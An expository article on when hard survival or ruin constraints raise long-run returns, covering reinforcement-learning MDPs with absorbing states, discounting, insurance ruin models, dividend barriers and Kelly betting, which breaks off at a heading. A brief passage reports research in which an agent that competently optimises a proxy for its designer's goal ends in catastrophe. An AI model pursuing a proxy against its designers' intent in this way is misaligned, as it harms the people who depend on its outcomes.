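# When hard survival constraints raise rather than lower long-run returns for agents

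## What counts as a survival constraint and as a long-run return

A survival constraint is a rule that forbids an agent, such as a gambler, insurer, bank or robot, from taking any action whose chance of ruin exceeds a stated limit. Ruin is a loss after which the agent can earn nothing more or can never get back to where it was. Such a rule may raise the agent's long-run return by keeping it able to earn, although people usually think of the rule as giving up some gain in exchange for survival. Whether it raises the return depends on how one measures the return and on how well the agent was choosing before the rule applied.

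A delivery robot described in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the definitions. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery, minus one point for every time step the trip takes. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points, but it goes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot and ends all its future deliveries. The safe route avoids the crowd, takes 20 steps and earns 80 points.

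Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. For the robot, always taking the direct route is one policy and always taking the safe route is another. Destruction is an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. Many models also include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

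The absorbing state also needs a score, which is usually zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an idealised agent which knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and will seek it if they are always negative. In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if death always scores zero, adding a constant to the other rewards can make a cautious agent suicidal. Ruin therefore lowers returns only where continuing is worth more than stopping, as it is for the robot.

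### A limit on risk and a fine for ruin

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, express the survival constraint as a limit on a policy's risk, which they define as the probability that the agent ever enters one of a set of error states. They then look for the highest-value policy whose risk stays below a chosen threshold. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar constraint, which requires the agent to remain inside a safe set over the whole horizon with at least a stated probability.

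What the limit applies to matters as much as its size. If the robot's owner accepts a 2% risk on any single trip, the robot may take the direct route every time. If the owner accepts a 5% risk over the robot's whole life, it may take the direct route five times, for a combined risk of 4.9%, and must then keep to the safe route. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven formulations. One of the most popular limits the expected sum of safety costs, with later costs discounted. This kind of limit can allow behaviour that is certain to end in ruin. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that always goes through the crowd would meet a limit of 0.1, because its discounted expected count of destructions is only 0.086, even though it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

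A rule that covers only the next action can also apply too late. Once a robot has driven off a shelf, no action can save it, even though it has not yet hit the floor. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain the "viability kernel", the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely. A workable ban has to keep the agent inside that set, which requires some knowledge of its boundary.

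A penalty, unlike a constraint, is a finite deduction from the score for a bad outcome, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 will prefer the safe route once the penalty for destruction exceeds about 4,750 points. If the rewards on both routes double, that threshold rises to about 9,500, and a robot facing a 5,000-point penalty goes back to the crowd. A constraint would hold at either reward level. Geibel and Wysotzki also object, on practical grounds, that a designer who sets a large negative reward still does not know how likely the agent is to enter the error state.

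Massiani and colleagues prove that in deterministic systems where failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, a large enough finite penalty for failure always gives the same optimal behaviour as an outright ban. Larger penalties do no harm, at least in theory. The required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's horizon, so it can be enormous for a short-sighted agent.

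The equivalence breaks down when the limit is above zero. In their counterexample, an agent can stay put and earn nothing or take a step that earns one point and leads to failure. Under the limit they choose, the best permitted policy takes that step with probability 0.1. The agent always takes the step if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally good, so no penalty makes the permitted policy the only optimal one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more broadly that ordinary reward functions cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks.

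Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, find a similar failure in the training of neural networks. They also argue that constraints make engineers more accountable, because everyone can see when a stated limit is relaxed, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They think a penalty may be better for a mere preference, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

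### Four meanings of long-run return

"Long-run return" is an umbrella term, and the robot's two routes change places depending on what one puts under it.

The first thing one might compute is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Per trip, as Baumann and colleagues note, the direct route comes out ahead, at about 89 points against 80. Per time step it looks better still, because two direct trips fit into the time of one safe trip. But the robot has to be alive to make the next trip. After n direct trips its expected total is

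90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

which never passes 8,910 points, however long the robot works. In the same time the safe route earns 40n points and keeps climbing. The lines cross at about 190 direct trips, or 1,900 time steps, where the direct route has earned 7,590 points in expectation and the safe route 7,600. (If trips are scarce and time is not, the crossing comes much earlier, at 23 trips.) So an owner who plans to scrap the robot after 1,000 steps should send it through the crowd, for an expected 5,650 points against 4,000.

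The discounted total weighs early points more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end date, the direct route is worth 770 points and the safe route 359.

The typical outcome is the median robot's result. Half of all robots on the direct route are gone by the 69th trip, so the median robot makes 68 deliveries and earns 6,120 points. The expected total is higher because a few lucky robots survive for hundreds of trips. Between roughly 1,540 and 1,900 steps, the expected total is still higher on the direct route, but the median total is already higher on the detour.

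| Measure | Direct route | Safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total over 1,700 steps | 7,296 | 6,800 | Direct |
| Median total over 1,700 steps | 6,120 | 6,800 | Safe |
| Discounted total, factor 0.99, no end date | 770 | 359 | Direct |
| Average per step, no end date | 0 | 4 | Safe |

The fourth meaning, the growth rate, applies to agents whose wealth compounds. The robot's points only add up, so the table uses the average per step instead. When wealth compounds, expected wealth and the growth rate can give extremely different results. For example, if an agent stakes everything each round on a bet that doubles its money 99 times in 100 and otherwise loses it all, its expected wealth nearly doubles every round, but its long-run growth rate is minus infinity.

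Baumann and colleagues present the robot as a warning about averages over many possible outcomes, but the example supports a somewhat weaker warning. Only the average over a single trip is misleading, because choosing the route with the highest expected total over a long enough period also rules out the direct route. Their deeper objection to expected values concerns rewards that compound, which ergodicity economics studies.

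### Why a ban cannot help a perfect optimiser

Whichever measure of long-run return is used, a survival constraint cannot raise the highest return available to the agent. Let J(π) be the return of policy π under the chosen measure. Wachi and colleagues describe a safety constraint as confining the agent to a subset of all its policies. The best policy in that subset, c, also belongs to the full set, so J(c) cannot be higher than the maximum of J over the full set. An agent already achieving that maximum keeps the same return if the constraint permits one of the best policies, and gets a lower return otherwise.

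The proof holds for any J, including the expected total, the median and the growth rate, but it assumes that the ban does nothing except remove options. A perfect optimiser therefore cannot gain from the ban unless others react to it. For example, a firm that binds itself to a loss limit may get cheaper credit, which changes J.

A hard constraint may considerably lower the return of an agent that already plans well, as the robot shows. If it has exactly 1,900 steps, the horizon at which the two routes tie, and plans perfectly for the expected total, it will take the safe route 55 times and then the direct route 80 times, because it has more future points to lose early on than near the end. This plan earns about 9,320 points in expectation, compared with about 7,600 for either route alone. A permanent ban on the crowd would therefore lower the robot's expected total by about 1,720 points.

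The ban can therefore raise the long-run return only if the agent differs from the perfect optimiser in the proof. Let K be the quantity the agent actually maximises, computed from its own beliefs, and let J still be the return its owner cares about. By the same proof, the ban can never raise K, so even an agent that the ban helps will judge it harmful or irrelevant. The ban can raise J, but only if J and K give different rankings of the policy the agent would choose freely and the one it chooses under the ban.

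### A robot that does not look far enough ahead

The discount factor gives the robot such a gap. Write g for the discount over ten steps, that is, the discount factor raised to the tenth power, and let the points arrive at the end of each trip. The direct route is then worth 89.1g / (1 − 0.99g) and the safe route 80g² / (1 − g²). Setting the two equal gives

9.9g² + 80g = 89.1,

so g is about 0.992 and the discount factor about 0.9992 per step. Below that value the robot goes through the crowd, and above it the robot takes the detour without anyone telling it to.

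The break-even discount factor is close to 1, where small differences change an agent's horizon a lot. The horizon is roughly one divided by the gap between the discount factor and 1. That is 100 steps for 0.99, a common setting in reinforcement learning, and about 1,240 for the break-even value. At 0.99, the discounted value of the robot's entire future is only 770 points, so a 1% chance of losing it lowers the expected return by fewer than 8 points. The shortcut gives 10 points more than the detour and saves 10 steps, so the robot prefers it.

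Suppose the owner now bans the direct route and runs the robot for 10,000 steps. The expected total rises from about 8,910 points to 40,000, but the robot's discounted return falls from 770 to 359. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on why the discount factor was set to 0.99. If the owner really does prefer early points that strongly, perhaps because a new model will soon make the robot obsolete, the ban is harmful. Often, though, the discount factor isn't based on anyone's preference. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) observe in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that in some applications it is just an artificial parameter used to make the learning algorithm converge or to stabilize its estimates. In those cases, the ban corrects a side effect of using that parameter.

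In principle, one could simply set the discount factor higher. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that maximises the discounted total also maximises the long-run average. The robot's 0.9992 is such a threshold. The threshold exists because each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, so the ranking of any two policies whose values ever differ can change only finitely many times as the discount factor approaches 1.

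Planning far enough ahead can take a lot of computation. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier results in which the horizon an agent needs is of the order of 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. For a problem with 90 states, that means about a billion steps, and the work of computing a policy grows with the horizon. These are worst cases, constructed to be hard, but they suggest that short-sighted agents will persist even though the problem is known.

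The ban is redundant for an agent that looks far enough ahead. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the robot values the safe route at nearly 40,000 points and the direct route at 8,100. How far ahead an agent must look depends on the size of the risk. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, computed optimal policies for an agent that moves along a line with an absorbing catastrophe at one end. In one case, a safe action gains 1 unit, while a risky one gains 24 units with probability 65% and loses 30 otherwise. Although the agent's discount factor was only 0.95 and the risky action had the higher average gain per step, the agent chose the safe action without a rule in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe. A 35% chance of immediate ruin is enough to deter even a short-sighted agent, but the robot's 1% chance is too small to do so.

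In Chen's other case, both actions lose units on average. The safe action always loses 16 units, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 40% and otherwise loses 50. In the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, the agent correctly takes the risky action, because the "safe" one would cause the catastrophe immediately. A rule against every action with a substantial chance of ruin would leave the agent with no permitted action in those states.

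### The other gaps

A short horizon is one reason an agent may maximise something other than what its owner judges it by. There are many others, because the agent and the judge are often different parties. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats separately the case where a designer holds the preferences and an agent does the maximising. The mismatch can also arise when one person is both agent and judge. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) models an agent that counts the full cost of its next step but discounts all later costs. Such an agent can sometimes reach its goal more efficiently when some of its options are removed.

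Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take this idea furthest. They consider an agent that optimises a proxy for what the designer wants, and give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is harmless but highly competent optimisation of the proxy ends in catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount then makes outcomes good as well as safe. Because the limit applies to the agent's general capabilities rather than to particular risky actions, the result supports the reasoning about the gap between the proxy and the designer's goal more than it supports survival constraints as such.

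An agent can also have the right objective but misjudge the odds. If the far-sighted robot, with a discount factor of 0.9999, believes that the crowd destroys one robot in a thousand trips when the true rate is one in a hundred, it values the direct route at about 44,900 points and takes it, but the policy is really worth 8,100. A ban would have been worth almost 32,000 points to the robot. Whoever writes the ban, however, must know the odds better than the robot does, or at least know that the robot tends to underestimate the risk.

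An agent that is still learning may have little idea of the odds. The usual remedy is to try each route, but a robot that the crowd puts out of action can't use what it learned. Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that this assumption fails wherever an agent can't recover by itself from a catastrophic action. The danger for a learner is a trap, which is a state, unknown to it at first, from which good long-run performance is no longer possible.

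Finally, someone else may bear the loss. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant where excess temperature or pressure may cause an explosion. The controller's return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake. A controller that maximises yield can therefore be far-sighted and well informed and still run a risk that the neighbours would never accept. Conversely, an owner with many spare robots loses only one machine when a robot fails, and may reasonably want each robot to take a chance that would be ruinous for one working alone.

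## Ruin: how small risks add up, and when survival and profit conflict

An agent that takes a small risk of ruin many times can end up running a large one. If the chance of ruin is p on every exposure, the agent survives n exposures with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. At one chance in 10,000, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 exposures, a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 and a 0.7% chance of surviving 50,000. Someone who ran this risk once a day would have an even chance of lasting 19 years. For a 95% chance of surviving 10,000 exposures, the risk on each one would have to be about one in 195,000.

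Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their argument for caution on this arithmetic. They write that anyone who keeps accepting a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin "will eventually go bust with probability 1", and conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The claim about eventual ruin is true if the risk never falls below some fixed positive level, but not for repeated risks in general.

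### Risks that shrink

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chance of ruin in each period for an agent that has survived until then. The agent survives n periods with probability

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If every one of these risks is below 1, the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. If the sum is infinite, ruin is certain, because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), so the chance of surviving the first n periods is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which goes to zero as n grows. If the sum is finite, the risks remaining after some period add up to less than one half. The agent has a positive chance of reaching that point, because each earlier risk is below 1, and from then on it has a better than even chance of never being ruined.

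An agent has a chance of surviving forever only if its risk of ruin in each period shrinks fast enough. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n periods is 1/(n + 1), so ruin is certain. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is one half. Even certain ruin can be too remote to matter. If the risk is 1% in the first period, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the risks add up to infinity, so ruin is certain, but the agent still has an 81% chance of surviving a billion periods.

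Suppose the delivery robot learned from each trip through the crowd, so that its 1% risk halved every time. The risks would add up to 2%, leaving a 98% chance of surviving forever. Over 1,000 time steps, its expected return would be about 8,820 points on the direct route, against 4,000 on the safe one. Permanently banning the robot from the crowd would then reduce the owner's expected return by more than half.

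### The gambler's ruin

For many agents, the risk shrinks because their capital grows. The simplest case is a gambler who has k units of capital and stakes one unit per round, winning with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. (From here on, p is the chance of winning.) Let r be the chance that the gambler's capital ever falls one unit below its current level. To go broke, the gambler has to fall by one unit k times, and each fall has the same chance, so the probability of ruin is r^k. After one round the gambler is either one unit down already, or one unit up and has to fall twice. Therefore

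r = q + pr²,

which has the solutions r = 1 and r = q/p. When p is above one half, the gambler's capital grows without limit in the long run, so r can't be 1, and the probability of ruin is

(q/p)^k.

When p is one half or less, q/p is at least 1, so r = 1 is the only possible probability and ruin is certain.

With p = 0.55, a gambler with 10 units has a 13.4% chance of ever going broke, and a gambler with 20 units has a 1.8% chance. Doubling the capital squares the probability of ruin. Doubling the stake has the same effect as halving the capital, so a gambler who has 10 units and stakes two at a time has a 37% chance of ruin. A smaller advantage requires much more capital. With p = 0.51, the gambler needs about 100 units to reduce the risk to 1.8%.

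This gambler is a counterexample to the general claim by Taleb and colleagues. The game never ends, and a long enough losing streak could ruin the gambler at any time. But the gambler who starts with 20 units has a 98% chance of never going broke, because winnings build up a buffer that makes each further stretch of play safer.

### The insurer's version

Actuaries use a similar model for insurance companies. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced it in 1903, Harald Cramér republished the work in the 1930s, and it is now called the Cramér-Lundberg model. Hernández and Junca (2014), in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint*, write the insurer's surplus at time t, before any dividends, in essentially this form:

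X(t) = u + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)).

Here u is the starting capital and c is the premium income per unit of time. N(t) is the number of claims up to time t, which arrive at random at an average rate of λ. The Ys are the sizes of the claims, which are independent of each other and follow the same distribution. Ruin happens when the surplus first falls below zero. If premiums exceed the average cost of claims, so that c is greater than λ times the average claim, the probability of ruin ψ(u) satisfies

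ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru).

Actuaries call R the adjustment coefficient. It is the positive solution of λ(E[e^(RY)] − 1) = cR, where E is the expected value, and it measures how quickly extra capital reduces the risk. The equation keeps the expected value of e^(−RX(t)) constant over time, at its starting value of e^(−Ru). At ruin the surplus is negative, so e^(−RX) is more than 1. The probability of ruin therefore can't exceed e^(−Ru). The gambler's formula has the same form, with R equal to the logarithm of p/q.

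*Company Value with Ruin Constraint in Lundberg Models* (Hipp, 2018) uses an example in which an insurer receives one claim per period on average, claim sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and premiums are 2 per period. R is then 0.5. With a starting capital of 2, the bound on the probability of ruin is 36.8%, and the true probability is 18.4%. If the insurer charged only 1.3 per period, R would fall to 0.23, and the capital needed to keep the bound at 1% would rise from about 9 to 20.

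The bound fails when very large claims are too common. For claims with a power-law distribution, E[e^(RY)] is infinite for every positive R, so no adjustment coefficient exists, and extra capital reduces the risk of ruin far more slowly. The argument made by Taleb and colleagues is stronger here, since they stress that in such "fat-tailed" domains most of the harm comes from the largest single event.

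### Dividends that make ruin certain

So far the insurer has paid nothing to its owners. Hernández and Junca point out that if it avoids ruin in this model, it ends up with an infinite amount of money, which they call quite unrealistic. Owners want to be paid, and in 1957 Bruno de Finetti proposed a different objective, which Loeffen (2008), in *On Optimality of the Barrier Strategy in de Finetti's Dividend Problem*, describes as maximising the expected sum of discounted dividends from the start until ruin.

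In many versions of the problem, the best plan is a barrier, under which the insurer pays nothing while its surplus is below a certain level and pays out everything above it. Loeffen notes that a more complicated plan does better for some claim distributions. Under a barrier plan, ruin is eventually certain. The surplus can never grow past the barrier, so the chance that a run of claims will wipe it out within a given number of periods never falls below some fixed level above zero. By paying out the excess, the insurer gives up the growing buffer that made the gambler's risks shrink.

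In *Company Value with Ruin Constraint in a Discrete Model* (2018), Hipp models an insurer that each period gains one unit with probability 0.7 or loses one with probability 0.3, and is ruined if its surplus falls below zero. The discount rate is 3% per period. With a starting surplus of 4, an insurer that never pays dividends has only a 1.4% chance of ruin, but its owners receive nothing. The best plan for the owners is to pay out everything above 4 units, which is worth 13.10 to them. The company then lasts 286 periods on average.

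The company lasts much longer when the discount rate is lower, because the owners lose less by waiting for their money. If the rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, the best barrier rises from 4 units to 10, and the average lifetime from the same starting surplus rises from 286 periods to about 48,000, though ruin is still certain. Without any discounting, no barrier is best, since a higher one always brings a larger expected total.

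De Finetti's insurer already maximises the owners' return, so a survival constraint can only lower it. But the loss may be small. If the owners must keep the probability of ruin at or below 20%, Hipp finds a plan worth 12.91, only 1.5% less than the unconstrained value. The plan starts with the same barrier of 4 units, raises it in steps to 24, and finally stops paying dividends. The later risks shrink as the barrier rises. The owners lose little because the plan mostly holds back distant dividends, and at a discount rate of 3% per period, a dividend 100 periods away is worth only about 5% as much as one today. This discounting is also why the owners would accept certain ruin without the constraint.

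A stricter limit on the probability of ruin can cost a company's owners a great deal. In Hipp's Lundberg example, again with a starting capital of 2, the company is worth 22.12 to its owners without a constraint, but ruin is certain. Limiting the probability of ruin to 20% lowers that value by about 9%, to 20.15. The probability of ruin is 18.4% even if the company never pays a dividend. Lowering the limit from 20% to 18.4% therefore rules out all dividends and leaves the company worth nothing to its owners.

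How the insurer meets the limit also matters. The best of the simpler plans in which the barrier rises at a steady rate is worth only 17.30 under the same 20% limit. Reinsurance, which passes part of large claims to another company for a fee, helps more. With reinsurance, the company is worth 25.12 without a limit and at least 23.77 with the probability of ruin capped at 5%. The reinsured company under the stricter limit is therefore worth more than the original company under no limit. This gain comes from reinsurance rather than the limit, because an unconstrained insurer would buy reinsurance too.

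Hernández and Junca limit the timing of ruin instead of its probability. They require the insurer's expected discounted lifetime to be at least as long as that of a company certain to last T periods. In one example with T = 20, an insurer with starting capital below about 4.2 cannot meet this requirement even if it never pays a dividend. Hernández, Junca and Moreno-Franco (2016), in *A Time of Ruin Constrained Optimal Dividend Problem*, extend the analysis to a wider class of models and prove that whenever the constraint leaves any slack, some finite penalty for early ruin leads the insurer to the same plan. Hipp's discrete model, however, has a gap like the one in Massiani and colleagues' counterexample. A penalty of 2.93 gives a 20.15% probability of ruin and a penalty of 2.94 gives 19.98%, but no penalty gives exactly 20%.

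Policyholders also have an interest in the company. Hipp quotes Karl Borch, who wrote in 1963 that a manager concerned with policyholders' security would probably try to balance it against profit, though "it is not easy to specify how this should be done". A constraint that costs the owners 1.5% may be well worth it to policyholders whose claims would otherwise go unpaid.

### Firms that maximise profit and fail

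Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, apply the same reasoning to firms in general. They were answering the argument, associated with Milton Friedman, that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profit. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate randomly around a positive average, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Profit means the expected total of discounted withdrawals. They prove that the most profitable plan is again a barrier, and that a firm following it will fail with probability one, in a finite time on average.

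For example, a firm might have $100 million in capital and earn an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, when the interest rate is 5%. If it withdraws a constant w million a year, with w below 10, Dutta and Radner's formula gives its chance of surviving for ever as 1 − e^(−(10 − w)/2). The table compares three of these constant-withdrawal plans with the profit-maximising barrier and with a plan that keeps a reserve.

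| Plan | Chance of surviving for ever | Value to owners ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw nothing | 99.3% | 0 |
| Withdraw 5 a year | 91.8% | 96 |
| Withdraw 9 a year | 39.3% | 152 |
| Withdraw everything above 143.8 until capital first falls to 60, then nothing | 95.0% | 149 |
| Withdraw everything above 83.8 | 0% | 216 |

A survival constraint of 95% would therefore cost these owners at most $67 million, or 31% of the firm's value. The reserve plan is worth almost as much as withdrawing $9 million a year and is far safer, so a firm that survives by paying small, steady dividends may be giving up more than it needs to. The profit-maximising firm is certain to fail eventually, but if it starts at the barrier, it lasts about 121 years on average.

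Whether survival and profit conflict depends on how one defines profit. Dutta and Radner considered defining it as earnings instead of withdrawals. The most profitable plan would then be to never withdraw anything, which is also the safest. They rejected this definition because investors would never get anything back.

Dutta and Radner show that a firm that doesn't maximise profit can still attract investors if it is productive enough to pay the market rate of return with something to spare. As new firms keep arriving, those that will never fail accumulate, while profit-maximising firms eventually fail about as fast as new ones enter. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that didn't maximise profit. This doesn't show that their caution made their owners richer, because the sample leaves out the firms that paid more and then failed (survivorship bias).

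The result has limits. A firm that runs out of capital isn't ruined if its owners can cheaply put in more whenever this happens. Dutta and Radner reply that if the cost rises each time, the owners will eventually prefer to close the firm. They also concede that Friedman's argument holds if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, use a different model and reach the opposite conclusion, that market selection favours firms that maximise profit.

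A profit-maximising manager may still be careful. In Dutta and Radner's model, where the manager chooses how much risk to take, a manager whose capital is almost gone picks the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. Someone who cared only about survival would make the same choice. Near the barrier, the manager picks the highest average earnings, whatever the variance.

### Bold play at bad odds

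Caution near ruin can be the wrong policy when the odds are unfavourable and the agent must reach a target. Suppose a gambler has 10 units, owes 20 by morning, and can only place even-money bets that win 45% of the time. The return is the probability of reaching 20, so ending with 19 units is no better than ending with none. Schweinsberg, in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, recounts Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's proof that the best strategy in such a game is "bold play". The gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

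Bold play gives this gambler a 45% chance of success on a single bet, while staking one unit at a time gives only a 12% chance. Every unit staked loses a tenth of a unit on average, and the cautious gambler stakes about 76 units in total, compared with 10 for the bold one. Discounting doesn't change the best strategy in this game, because a gambler who values early success has even less reason to play slowly.

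Suppose a survival constraint forbids any bet that could leave the gambler with nothing. If bets must be in whole units, the gambler always has to keep one unit back, which lowers the best possible chance of success from 45% to 41.4%. The constraint also does little for survival, because a gambler who is down to the last unit may not bet it and so can never get back to 10.

Caps on the size of each bet can reduce the chance of success much more. The best chance is 40.1% with a cap of 5 units, 26.8% with a cap of 2, and 11.9% with a cap of 1. At each of these caps the gambler does best by betting as boldly as the cap allows, although Schweinsberg proves that this isn't true for every cap.

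The advice reverses when the odds are good. If the gambler wins 55% of the time, staking everything gives a 55% chance of reaching 20 units, while staking one unit at a time gives 88%, the highest chance possible with whole-unit bets. A one-unit cap would then not reduce the chances of a gambler who plays well, and would greatly improve the chances of one who would otherwise have staked everything. A gambler with good odds who has no target and wants wealth to grow as fast as possible needs a different rule for choosing the stake, known as the Kelly rule.

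## The Kelly rule: betting for the fastest growth

The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to stake on each bet in a long series of favourable bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible. Gamblers and investors call this share the Kelly fraction. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule in 1956.

Suppose a bet on a fair coin adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes 40% of it on tails, and the bettor stakes the same fraction f of current wealth in every round. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05f per round. This factor is highest when f = 1, so a bettor who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything every round. Hsieh and Barmish (2017) make this point in *On Kelly Betting* for any bet with even a slight advantage.

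Over a long series, however, heads and tails come up about equally often. One of each multiplies the wealth of a bettor who stakes everything by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5.1% per round. For other stakes, one heads and one tails multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

This is highest at f = 0.25, where it equals 1.0125 and wealth grows by about 0.62% per round. At f = 0.5 it equals 1, so wealth doesn't grow, and at higher f wealth shrinks.

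The same method works for other bets. Suppose the bettor wins b per unit staked with probability p and loses a per unit staked with probability q = 1 − p. The logarithm of wealth after n rounds is a sum of n independent terms, so its average increase per round approaches the expected value of one term:

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − af).

Maximising long-run growth therefore means maximising expected log wealth. Setting the derivative to zero gives pb/(1 + bf) = qa/(1 − af), and so

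f* = (pb − qa)/(ab).

This is the expected gain per unit staked, divided by the product of the possible gain and the possible loss. The same form appears in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*. For the coin, it gives 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4) = 25%. For an even-money bet, it gives p − q, so a gambler who wins 55% of the time should stake 10%. If the expected gain is zero or negative, the best stake is zero.

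The table shows what happens to a bettor who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds with the coin.

| Share staked | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40% | $149 | $165 |
| 12.5% | 0.47% | $159 | $186 |
| 25% | 0.62% | $186 | $346 |
| 50% | 0 | $100 | $1,181 |
| 100% | −5.1% | $0.52 | $13,150 |

The expected wealth of $13,150 comes from a few very lucky players. A bettor who stakes everything needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is 14%. Economists dispute whether this gap between the expected and typical results makes expected value the wrong standard in general.

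### What a cap on stakes does to growth

Suppose a rule caps the stake at c, and a bettor who would otherwise stake a larger amount f now stakes c. The bettor's growth rate changes from g(f) to g(c), so the cap raises growth only if g(c) is greater than g(f).

With this coin, stakes of 10% and 40% give the same growth, because the growth curve is symmetric around its peak at 25%. A 10% cap therefore helps anyone who would have staked more than 40% and hurts anyone who would have staked between 10% and 40%. Under this cap, a bettor who would have staked everything goes from losing 5.1% per round to gaining 0.40%, while the growth of a bettor who would have staked 25% falls from 0.62% to 0.40%. A cap of 25% or more can't lower anyone's growth, since every stake it forbids gives slower growth than staking at the cap, but choosing such a cap requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

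A rule that only forbids losing everything would not help here. Tails always leaves 60% of the bettor's wealth, so if money is infinitely divisible, no finite number of rounds can bring it to zero. The bettor who stakes everything could obey such a rule and still have a median of 52 cents after 100 rounds.

### Why the Kelly bettor never stakes everything on a bet that could lose it all

The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If a bet has any chance of leaving the bettor with nothing, its expected log wealth is minus infinity, and no gain can make up for that, so not betting is always better. A ban on risking everything therefore removes only bets that a Kelly bettor would never make. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, note that keeping back any cash is enough to keep wealth above zero.

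The bettor may still lose almost everything. For an even-money bet that wins 99% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 98%. Hsieh and Barmish calculate that someone who makes this bet 252 times has a 92% chance of losing 98% of their wealth at least once. But wealth grows by about 89% per round on average, and six wins in a row more than make up for one such loss.

A bettor can recover from losses only if they can keep betting with whatever is left, and a minimum stake can prevent this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, observes that if capital comes in whole units, a Kelly bettor can be reduced to a single unit and then has to stop, which is ruin even though wealth isn't zero. The minimum stake also does harm before that point. A gambler who wins 55% of even-money bets and has only five units must stake at least 20%, which is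 double the Kelly fraction and slightly lowers expected log wealth.

An account can also close while there is still money in it, for example because a lender demands repayment. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024), which treats a statistical test as a series of bets, notes that an investigator with a limited budget may regard a fall to one eighth of the starting wealth as ruin. The risk of such a fall is large for a Kelly bettor. With the coin, the expected value of 1/wealth stays constant at the Kelly stake, because

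½ × (1/1.125) + ½ × (1/0.9) = 1.

The chance of ever falling to a given share of the starting wealth is at most that share, by the same argument that gave the insurer's bound on ruin. An account that closes at half its starting wealth has a 45% to 50% chance of closing at some point. Ordinary log wealth doesn't include the value of the bets the account would have made if it had stayed open.

The log objective protects investors only from outcomes included in the calculation, so sudden jumps cause trouble for those who assume that prices move smoothly and that they can sell on the way down. Hsieh and Barmish use a bet that gains 15% with probability 95% and loses 95% otherwise. A standard formula for smoothly moving prices, the average return divided by its variance, recommends staking 165% of wealth, borrowing the extra. One bad outcome would then cost the investor 157% of their wealth. Even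 without borrowing, staking everything shrinks wealth by about 1.7% per round over the long run, while staking the true Kelly fraction of 67% grows it by 4.1%.

### What the optimality theorems prove

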